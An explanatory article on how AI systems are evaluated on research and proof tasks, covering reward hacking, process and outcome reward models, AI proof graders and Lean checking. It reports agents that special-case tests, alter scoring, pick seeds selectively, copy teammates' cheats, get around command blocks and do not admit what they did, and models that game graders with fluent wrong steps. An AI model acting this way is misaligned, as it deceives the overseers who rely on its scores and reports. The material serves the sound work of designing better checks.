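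Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The answer would be absent from the training data, but graders could still compare the result with an established theory, which they can't do for an open problem. However, developers would have to train a capable model on the much smaller stock of text available by 1911, and keep out later editions with modern notes. The people running the test would also know the answer, so they could steer the model towards it through the questions they chose. And Einstein had already published special relativity in 1905 and a 1911 paper on how gravity bends light, so the model would start with part of the work done.

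## Reward hacking: high scores obtained by gaming the check

A system that has never seen the answer and can't work it out may still get a high score by exploiting the check. This is possible because nearly every check measures a proxy, something easier to measure than what the evaluator cares about. Passing a set of tests is a proxy for working code, and accuracy on a collection of X-rays is a proxy for skill at diagnosis. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how researchers trained models to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the models learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients. This raised their scores, but they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Training had rewarded the models for using a helpful clue, so nobody would call them dishonest.

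AI agents can find such gaps by trial and error while they work. As with lucky guesses, exploits make up a larger share of successes on harder tasks. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of passing honestly and a 1% chance of passing through an exploit. About 2% of passes then come from exploits. If the task is so hard that the honest chance is also 1%, half of them do. If the task is impossible, all of them do, and an agent that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of passing at least once. Research tasks are often very hard, and evaluators tend to give agents a long time to work on them.

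### Gaming a research task

The crudest methods interfere with the check itself. An agent can special-case a test by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected output without solving the general problem. It can also alter the scoring, for instance by changing the tests or the program that computes the score. A reader of the submitted code has a good chance of noticing a special case, but altered scoring may be visible only in the execution record.

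An agent can also raise its score without tampering with the check by reporting results selectively. Training a model involves random choices, which depend on a starting number called a seed, so repeated runs give different scores. Suppose an agent trains ten models, each with a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and tests each on 100 questions. Their scores will typically be four or five points above or below 70%. The highest of the ten will be about 77% on average, so reporting only that score adds about seven points without any improvement in the models.

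Reporting a score on part of a test as a score on the whole has a similar effect. An agent that is short of time may test its models on 50 of 500 questions and present the result as a full score. A score on 50 questions is about three times as noisy as one on 500, so picking the highest of several scores inflates the result more. Shi and colleagues count this misreporting as reward hacking. They also count picking a seed by its score, and choosing a final model by its score on part of the test without confirming that score on the rest.

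Sometimes an agent skips the research altogether. In one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents use small training runs to predict how well a model would do with far more computing. The relationship between computing and performance is called a scaling law. Shi and colleagues cite an agent that predicted the scaling law without training models at different scales. Because researchers have published many scaling laws, an informed guess can come close, and checking only the prediction can't show whether it came from a guess or from careful experiments.

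### How often it happens

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an early account of the problem in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). Rogero reproduces its results for five versions of a prompt. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original version and stayed there when "Please do not cheat" was added. It was 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and also when the model was told that its work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. Asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended gave 95%. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs per version, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that the systems were aware that reward hacking went against users' intentions.

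*Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports much lower rates from another search, in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used language models to review its old test logs. Agents had succeeded by gaming the grader in 0.2% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on a set of cybersecurity tasks. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check in the software fail, but it disabled the check. On some of the security tasks, agents took down the target by a generic method instead of exploiting a particular flaw as intended.

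These figures are lower bounds and count only successful attempts. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. For example, some agents edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which did not raise their scores because the grader restores the original files before running them.

How often a model games its checks also depends heavily on the task. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of a single benchmark, MirrorCode. A general figure for how often AI systems game their checks would therefore mean little. It also isn't clear that the problem grows with capability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, but that more capable models didn't consistently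 attempt it more often.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams read one another's code and results, so they can also pick up one another's exploits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. (The total counts an agent again in each round, and four-fifths of it comes from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.)

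Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent that passed all the tests had therefore almost certainly broken the rules.

Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

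Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed the record's account of it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code instead of just running the tests approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents seem to treat approval as permission, but a rejected cheat still shows them a way to pass.

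Some agents cheated without an example to follow. Vaid accurately told 68 lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had an empty team record and weren't told this.

The largest experiments used networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

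Cheating wasn't universal. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different for other work, such as data analysis. But the experiments show that a careless check can do more harm than award one undeserved score, because other agents may take its approval as a guide to how they should act.

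### Better checks and fuller records

Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Hidden tests would catch most special-casing, because code that merely recognises the visible inputs will usually fail on others. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends hidden tests, along with protecting the files used in scoring and removing files that give away solutions. Agents have edited SWE-bench's test files to no effect, which shows that such measures are worth taking.

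Kirgis and colleagues warn that nobody can foresee every exploit, and an agent needs to find only one that the evaluator missed. Rogero describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Agents can also target the scoring system itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, relays METR's finding that agents in a cybersecurity test mainly tried to learn how the test scored them.

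Hidden tests may also help less than hoped. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to game and compared several ways of detecting the gaming. An LLM judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests brought only a minimal improvement.

The route can reveal things that no check of the result can. Suppose three agents each report a model that scores 77%. Ana's agent built a model that really is that good. Ben's agent built a 70% model and got lucky on its only run. Carla's agent trained ten 70% models and reported the best. A large new test would separate Ana's model from the other two, but it couldn't distinguish Ben's luck from Carla's selection, because both models would fall back to about 70%. The execution record would show one run for Ben's agent and ten for Carla's. This difference helps predict how the agents will behave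 on later tasks. Luck hurts Ben's agent as often as it helps, so it averages out over many tasks, but Carla's agent will overstate its results nearly every time.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could detect when an AI scientist had tried several methods and reported only those with the best test results. Given only the finished paper, the model caught 32% of such cases and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean ones, which is barely better than guessing. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, catching 67% and wrongly flagging 27%.

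Evaluators who know that an agent cheated still don't know how well it would have done honestly. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. Counting its cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

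An evaluator looking for cheating should read what the agent did as well as what it wrote. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked afterwards, models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules, which raises the question of what should count as cheating.

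### Telling a shortcut from a cheat

An agent that succeeds in an unexpected way may have cheated, or it may have had a better idea than the people who designed the task. To tell which, it helps to ask separately whether the agent broke a rule and whether its score still measures the intended skill.

CAISI's *Background* focuses on the score. It treats any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the instructions didn't forbid it and the agent couldn't have known. AISI's definition focuses more on conduct and covers actions outside the task's scope or against its rules.

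An RE-Bench agent predicted a scaling law without running the experiments. If its instructions asked only for a prediction, an informed guess broke no rule, and a researcher who could reliably make such guesses would be very useful. But the agent's score would still be no evidence that it can design and run experiments. If the instructions required experiments, the agent also broke a rule, which is a reason to distrust its other work.

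The rules have to be written down before anyone judges the route. A grader who decides what was allowed only after reading the record can call any surprising success a cheat, and may be tempted to if the result is unwelcome. CAISI found that its own rules were poor. One prompt told agents not to look up additional details about a software vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and study the software's source code, as human researchers would. The prompt also didn't require agents to use that vulnerability, so agents that disabled the target by other means hadn't broken any stated rule.

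The new prompt allows agents to study the source code but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability, and it states that an attempt fails if it reaches the outcome some other way. CAISI advises evaluators to state exactly the rules they intend to enforce. With the clearer prompts, CAISI's log-reading tool raised fewer false alarms.

Shi and colleagues build this requirement into their grading. They record each task's evaluation rules in a file, and their judge can mark an action as reward hacking only if it breaks a rule quoted from the task, that file or a short general list. Under Vaid's definition, code that named particular test inputs counted as cheating, but a general formula that happened to fit all the visible tests counted as honest, even though one of those tests was wrong.

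METR's experiment with prompts showed that written rules won't prevent cheating, and they won't cover every shortcut either. When an agent finds a shortcut that no rule forbids, it is probably fairest to let the result stand, report that the score doesn't measure the intended skill, and change the task before the next agent attempts it.

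## Models that grade reasoning steps and written proofs

A model writes far more solutions during training than experts could read, so developers train other models to grade them. These graders learn to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, in the case of an outcome reward model (ORM), or whether its steps are right, in the case of a process reward model (PRM). Both are usually language models that give a probability after each step, and they differ mainly in the labels they learn from.

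Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example of a correct answer reached through a faulty step. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

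An ORM's label is 1 at every step if the final answer matches the key and 0 at every step if it doesn't. A PRM's label at step *t* is 1 if steps 1 to *t* are all correct and 0 otherwise. The face-mask solution has three steps, counting the answer, so its ORM labels are 1, 1, 1 and its PRM labels are 1, 0, 0. Partway through a solution, an ORM's score therefore estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and a PRM's score estimates the chance that every step so far is correct.

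### One score from many steps

To compare whole solutions, an evaluator has to turn a PRM's list of scores into one number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used their PRM to estimate, separately for each step *t*, the probability *p*ₜ that the step is correct. They scored a solution with *n* steps as *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, which they treat as the probability that every step is correct.

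Multiplying step scores penalises longer solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a solution of ten steps scores 0.60 and one of thirty steps scores 0.21. This is fair if each step has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, because a longer argument is then more likely to contain an error. But a process reward model may give almost any sound step 0.95 because its scores are generally conservative, and then a solution scores lower for showing more of the work. Three big steps at 0.85 each score 0.61, slightly more than ten small ones at 0.95.

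The other common rule takes the minimum, the score of the weakest step. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 and one with thirty steps at 0.95 both score 0.95. But the minimum doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful. A solution with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.6 gets the same 0.6 as a solution with ten steps at 0.6, while their products are 0.55 and 0.006. Under either rule, a single step that the PRM misjudges can give a good solution a low score.

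Multiplying the step scores also suits only some PRMs. With labels like those in the face-mask example, each step's score already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying would count an early doubt again at every later step.

### Grade-school problems, graded both ways

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of outcome supervision (training with feedback on the final result) and process supervision (training with feedback on the steps). They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

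For outcome-based training, they showed the model five worked examples and had it write many solutions to each training problem. They then trained the model on the solutions with the right final answer and repeated the cycle. For process-based training, they trained the model to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. Some versions also used an ORM or a PRM, either to pick one of 96 solutions at test time or to supply the reward in further training. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions.

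The team measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer (final-answer error) and the rate of trace errors among correct answers. People looked for trace errors by reading 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model.

| What the model learned from | What picked the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
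| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Imitating human solutions hardly improved the answers, but it cut trace error by nearly half with majority voting and by almost two-thirds with an ORM. Outcome supervision was the more efficient choice for anyone who wants only right answers, since it needed a few characters of human-written text per question instead of a full solution.

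A model trained only on right answers never got below 12.4% trace error, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on PRM scores. But much of that gap comes from the starting point. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained only on right answers reached 3.7% when an ORM picked its solution. The measurements are also noisy. Two people judged the solutions, and the 12.4% figure would fall to 2.1% if an error counted only when both of them found it, or rise to 22.8% if one person finding it were enough.

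The ORM turned out to be a better judge of steps than its training would suggest. It had only ever learned whether final answers were right, yet its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with its own kind of label 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that an ORM finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer for itself. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. (They also give safety reasons for supervising the process, such as a weaker incentive to tamper with the feedback.)

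### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and much more feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping at the first wrong step in each solution. A model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The PRM and the ORM each picked the solution they scored highest, and a program checked its final answer. The PRM picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems and the ORM for 72.4%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. It also led by 72.9% to 63.8% on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the model was unlikely to have seen.

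However, the ORM had trained on a random sample of solutions, while the PRM had trained mostly on convincing solutions with wrong answers. To compare the kinds of training on the same solutions, the team ran a smaller experiment with three small graders, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. One grader received a label for every step up to the first mistake, one received a single label for whether all the steps were correct, and one learned only whether the final answer matched the key. The grader with step-by-step labels performed best, and the one trained only on final answers performed worst.

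The gap between the second and third graders comes from solutions that reach the right answer by luck, which an answer key labels as good. The gap between the first and second shows how much it helps to know where the first mistake is. Both gaps measure only how well the graders find right answers, because the program scored the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Lightman and colleagues didn't measure how many of those solutions were sound.

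### Step labels from sampled continuations

Labeling reasoning steps by hand is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to automate it. The method in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) needs only an answer key. A program cuts a solution off after each step, has a model finish it many times, and labels the step with the percentage of completions that reach the right answer.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is flawed because a step can lead to a right answer without being right. The step with "2 days in a day" would probably score close to 100%, because it already contains the answer, 12. Conversely, a correct step towards a very hard answer can score near zero because the model fails to finish.

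Scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none, fit this account. Fan and colleagues list scores for two graders built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The one trained on Lightman's human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on labels derived from sampled continuations scored 28.9. Their scores were fairly close on grade-school problems (68.2 and 62.5) but far apart on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH (44.3 and 7.7). The graders were also trained on different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

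These percentages can also mislead training if a developer adds them up as rewards. For example, a model that solves a problem 40% of the time might write two three-step solutions. In the first, the chance of success rises to 90%, stays there, then drops to zero because the final answer is wrong. In the second, it falls to 10%, then rises to 20% and finally 100%. Adding the percentages gives the wrong solution 90 + 90 + 0 = 180 points and the right one 10 + 20 + 100 = 130. Adding the changes at each step instead gives −40 and +60, because the changes always sum to the final percentage minus the starting one.

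*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves more generally that rewarding the change in expected success leads to the same best model as rewarding the result, while rewarding expected success itself can lead to a worse one. Neither rewarding the change nor rewarding the result penalises the face-mask error, which didn't lower the chance of a right answer.

### Whether step labels are necessary

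Jia and colleagues' main theorem concerns the broader question of how much a learner loses by never seeing step rewards. The learner has records of many solutions, each with only a total reward, and looks for step rewards whose sums fit those totals as closely as possible. Errors in the step rewards can cancel. If the learner sets one step's reward 0.3 too high and another's 0.3 too low, the total is still correct for every solution that contains both steps, but a new model that uses only the first will look better than it is.

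The theorem limits this danger. For any new model, the gap between its estimated and true average reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

√(*H*³ · *C* · log(|*R*|/δ) / *N*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *N* is the number of recorded solutions and |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a particular step from a particular position and how often the recorded solutions do.

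Coverage of single steps is a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole solutions. Suppose a game has thirty choices between left and right, and the position after each choice doesn't depend on the earlier ones. If the records come from random play, a player who always goes left makes each choice twice as often as it appears in the records, so *C* is 2. But that player's sequence of thirty lefts is about a billion times as common as in the records. A simple analysis of learning from totals would use the billion, which would make such learning look hopeless. Jia and colleagues show that the single-step coverage of 2 is enough. When many beginnings lead to the same position and many endings leave from it, the records pair each beginning with many endings, so a large error in one can't keep cancelling against errors in the other.

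Outcome supervision is therefore not exponentially harder than process supervision under these conditions, although it may still need more data. The bound grows with *H*³, so a solution three times as long needs 27 times as many records for the same guarantee.

Written reasoning does not fit the conditions well. When a model writes one word at a time, its state is the whole text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, while discussing a related training method, that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole solutions. Their result is more useful in settings such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same state.

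The theorem also doesn't address whether each step is sound, because it bounds the error in the total reward, not in any single step. If the total is 1 for a right final answer, the face-mask solution should get full reward however much data there is. This is consistent with both of Uesato's findings, that outcome supervision can match process supervision on final answers and that it can still produce more bad steps in the reasoning behind those answers.

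### Step checking learned from outcomes

Uesato's ORM learned to check steps to some extent as a by-product. Fan and colleagues designed a training method, TIPS, to strengthen this ability. A model reads someone else's solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward is 1 if that final prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it wrote about the steps.

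Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 79 without special training, and the much older o1-mini scored 87.9. When Fan and colleagues had a related model give labels without writing out its thoughts first, training raised its score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it wrote them out.

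They explain the effect with a lower bound on how much information the thoughts must contain about which steps are right. The bound starts with the uncertainty about the verdict before the model begins to think. It subtracts the uncertainty due to the model's wrong verdicts and the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew which steps were right. If half the solutions are correct and the model can't tell which before it thinks, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, 0.47 bits are subtracted. If the steps fully determine the verdict, nothing else is subtracted, and the thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

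The bound gets weaker when a verdict depends less on the steps, either because the answer was lucky or because a shortcut lets the model guess the verdict. Fan and colleagues saw what looked like a shortcut in one older Qwen model, whose verdicts improved while its step labels peaked early and then got worse. The gains were also smaller on agent tasks, where accuracy in finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the same 4-billion-parameter model. Agents often fail because they leave something out, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

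### Fluent wrong steps

A model can also game a PRM, usually with steps that read well but are wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a model that had to find the largest value of (*wx* + *xy* + *yz*) / (*w*² + *x*² + *y*² + *z*²) for positive numbers. The answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The model assumed that the four numbers are equal at the maximum and got 3/4. The assumption is false because *x* and *y* each appear in two of the products, while *w* and *z* each appear in only one. The rest of the solution was orderly, with plausible inequalities and consistent conditions, and the combined step score was 0.736.

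In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen models using only the product of a PRM's step scores as the reward, ignoring final answers. The models' solutions came to score 0.51 on average from that PRM but only 0.03 from a second PRM not used in training, and fewer than 2% of them had the right answer. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way got 31% right, compared with 71% after ordinary training on final answers. Scoring the work with another grader is an easy way to detect this kind of gaming, provided the two graders don't share the same weaknesses.

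Averaging step scores encourages padding instead. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) rewarded a very small model for the share of its steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. This model got 63.7% of answers right, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on final answers. But its solutions were longer, and only 22% of them were logically valid, compared with 40% for the other model. (These figures come from the paper's results; its abstract states the opposite.) Basing nine-tenths of the reward on steps and one-tenth on the final answer gave 61.1% accuracy and 60% validity. The validity figures are rough because they come from only 45 questions.

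Two methods from 2026 give priority to the final answer and use step scores only for comparisons. Both build on a common training method in which a model writes a group of solutions to each problem and learns from how each one did relative to the rest. If the whole group fails, every solution gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. Agrawal and colleagues found that this still happened on 40% of MATH problems after their 1.5-billion-parameter model had trained once on the full set.

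VeriGate uses the process reward model (PRM) only when all the sampled solutions to a problem are wrong. If some are right and some wrong, the model being trained learns from the final answers alone. When all are wrong, it learns from which steps led to continuations that scored above the group's average, so a stylistic trick that raises every score equally gains nothing. VeriGate raised a small model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 39.8% to 41.6%, and on a set of American contest problems from 15.1% to 27.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, most gains were two points or less.

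Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' method, PROGRS, uses step scores on every problem but first subtracts the average score of the group's wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score. In the example with four numbers, that average was 0.643, so the fluent wrong solution's bonus fell from 0.736 to 0.093. Wrong solutions get no bonus on average, but the higher-scoring ones still rank above the others. Training with PROGRS gave 74.9% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for training on final answers alone.

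These methods protect training from a bad PRM, but they do little about lucky answers. VeriGate does not check the steps of a solution whose final answer is right. PROGRS rewards all such solutions, though it gives a smaller bonus to those with poor steps. The main evidence for each method is accuracy on final answers, which does not show how much trace error remains. Agrawal and colleagues did find that the second PRM gave VeriGate's solutions an average score of 0.14, which is higher than 0.03 but still low.

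### Grading the grader's reasons

Many proofs have no final answer to check, so a grader has to judge the argument itself. (For proofs in a formal language, a program such as Lean can supply the reward.) *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for proofs in ordinary language. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score *s*′. The score should be 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with small errors or missing details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the expert's score. The verifier therefore earned 1 for matching the expert and 0 for giving full marks to a fatally flawed proof.

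This reward depends only on the score, not on the list of faults. If an expert gives a proof 0 because its fifth lemma is false, a verifier that gives it 0 for a wrong objection to the second lemma still earns the full reward. Like the model with the face masks, the verifier has reached the right answer for an invented reason, and anyone who used its report to repair the proof would repair the wrong part.

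Shao and colleagues responded with meta-verification, in which a second model, the meta-verifier, grades the verifier's reports. They trained it on reports that experts had scored for whether the faults were real and whether they justified the verifier's score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct verdict with invented faults earned little or nothing. The reports' average quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. However, both quality figures come from the meta-verifier, which the verifier had just been trained to satisfy. Some of the improvement could be the same kind of gaming that Agrawal and colleagues measured, and only new expert scores could rule that out.

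DeepSeek used the verifier to train a model to write proofs and then grade them. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. If the proof is worthless, calling it perfect earns 0, while an accurate list of its faults earns 0.24 out of a possible 1. In the last two rounds of training, the verifier also learned from labels produced entirely by repeated AI checks.

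On hard problems, the finished model searched for a proof that would pass 64 separate checks. It began with 64 proofs and checked each 64 times. It then wrote eight revisions of each of the best 64 proofs, each in response to a different report from the checks, and repeated this process up to 16 times. If one check has a 5% chance of noticing a fault, 64 independent checks miss it only 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they miss it 53% of the time, and if the model can't recognise the fault at all, further checks don't help. The search makes such faults more of a concern because 16 rounds can produce more than 8,000 proofs. If one in a thousand had a fault that the model can't recognise, the search would produce about eight such proofs.

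Experts read the best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions and judged 20 of the problems fully solved, including 11 of the 12 in the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. All 20 of those proofs had passed the 64 checks, and where the model failed, it usually reported the real faults itself. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and a test that let a false proof through one time in ten would still get 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time.

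### How often AI graders accept false proofs

When most of the proofs an AI grader reads are false, many of those it accepts can be false even if it rejects nearly all the false ones. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from research mathematics, of which they proved only 7% to 12%. Human experts confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs that an LLM judge had accepted, so at least one accepted proof in six was wrong. A judge with a low error rate could produce this result. For example, if 10 of 100 proofs are sound and a judge accepts 95% of those and 3.5% of the other 90, about a quarter of the proofs it accepts are false.

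On olympiad problems, where sound proofs are more common, some models accept far more than 3.5% of false proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,000 expert-graded solutions. When the model read each proof once, it accepted about 34% of the faulty ones, a figure calculated from the paper's other scores. The paper counted any proof with less than full marks as faulty, so some of these had only small gaps.

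Taking a majority vote over several readings barely helped. If a grader notices a certain fault in 30% of its readings, a majority of five readings will catch it only 16% of the time, but at least one will catch it 83% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore reject a proof if any reading finds a fault. In their best version, the model reads the whole proof and then rereads it in smaller and smaller pieces. This cut the share of faulty proofs accepted to 18%, but raised the share of sound proofs rejected from 8% to 15%.

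In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people planted subtle errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts and a range of models then graded the 48 solutions from 0 to 7. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, the experts scored 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 against the experts, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best model scored 0.53 without these aids, which are also missing for research problems. Of the four models the team examined most closely, three were too generous in a single reading, by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average, and the fourth was 0.7 points too strict. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may grade better.

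Graders are especially easy to fool when the statement to be proved is false. In one such case from *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test built on university mathematics, some models "proved" the statement by falsely asserting that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, an algebraic system in which every ideal comes from a single element. In fact, no single polynomial generates the ideal that *x* and *y* generate. Nearly every leading AI judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1. In another case, a model noticed that half of the statement was false and gave a counterexample. Gemini 3 Pro called this insight superior to the problem but took off 0.1 because the question had asked for a proof. A judge that behaves this way is unreliable on open conjectures, since some of them are false.

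Judges can also be too strict. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), an LLM often found real mistakes in students' proofs but took off more marks for them than the teaching assistants did. It also took off marks for skipping steps the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's. On one late part of a problem, two groups of teaching assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the LLM 33% of the time.

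Cheaper judge models can also distort comparisons between systems. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that several small or inexpensive models were either too inaccurate as judges or significantly biased towards the proofs of certain models. The team gave up on using LLMs to judge correctness and built its benchmark from problems with a final answer.

All of these error rates are accurate only if the human grades are right. Huang and colleagues rechecked 20 proofs that experts had passed and GPT-5 had rejected. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the experts had missed, in another nine it had found a minor one, and in two its objection was nonsense. When they did the same with a smaller Qwen model, 18 of its 20 objections were nonsense.

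## What a machine-checked proof settles

AI graders and experts can both miss a gap in a proof that reads well, but good writing has no effect on a proof checker such as Lean.

The idea behind such checkers is about a century old. David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. For example, if the list contains *A* and "*A* implies *B*", *B* may come next. Checking such a list takes no knowledge of the subject, so a computer can do it, but writing one by hand would be extremely tedious. Nesterov (2026) writes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that he knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit a paper written this way.

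Lean does most of that writing. The author, who may be a person or an AI system, states a theorem as a goal and then gives commands called tactics, which break the goal into simpler ones. To prove that a number is even and greater than 10, one tactic splits the goal in two, and others prove each half. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) goes all the way down to the axioms of mathematics. A small program called the kernel then checks the expanded proof. De Moura, who created Lean, describes the part that does the expanding as "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). If that part makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result.

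Because Lean checks the finished proof, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the tactics. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), a paper on machine discovery in combinatorics, used an AI system to fill gaps in its Lean proofs, and notes that this affected productivity but not what a reader has to trust.

A machine-checked proof is the strongest case for ignoring the route, since its validity doesn't depend on how the system found it. Hidden tests run a program on only some inputs, whereas a correct kernel checks the whole proof. But people still have to make sure that the kernel is correct and that it checked the right theorem.

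### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

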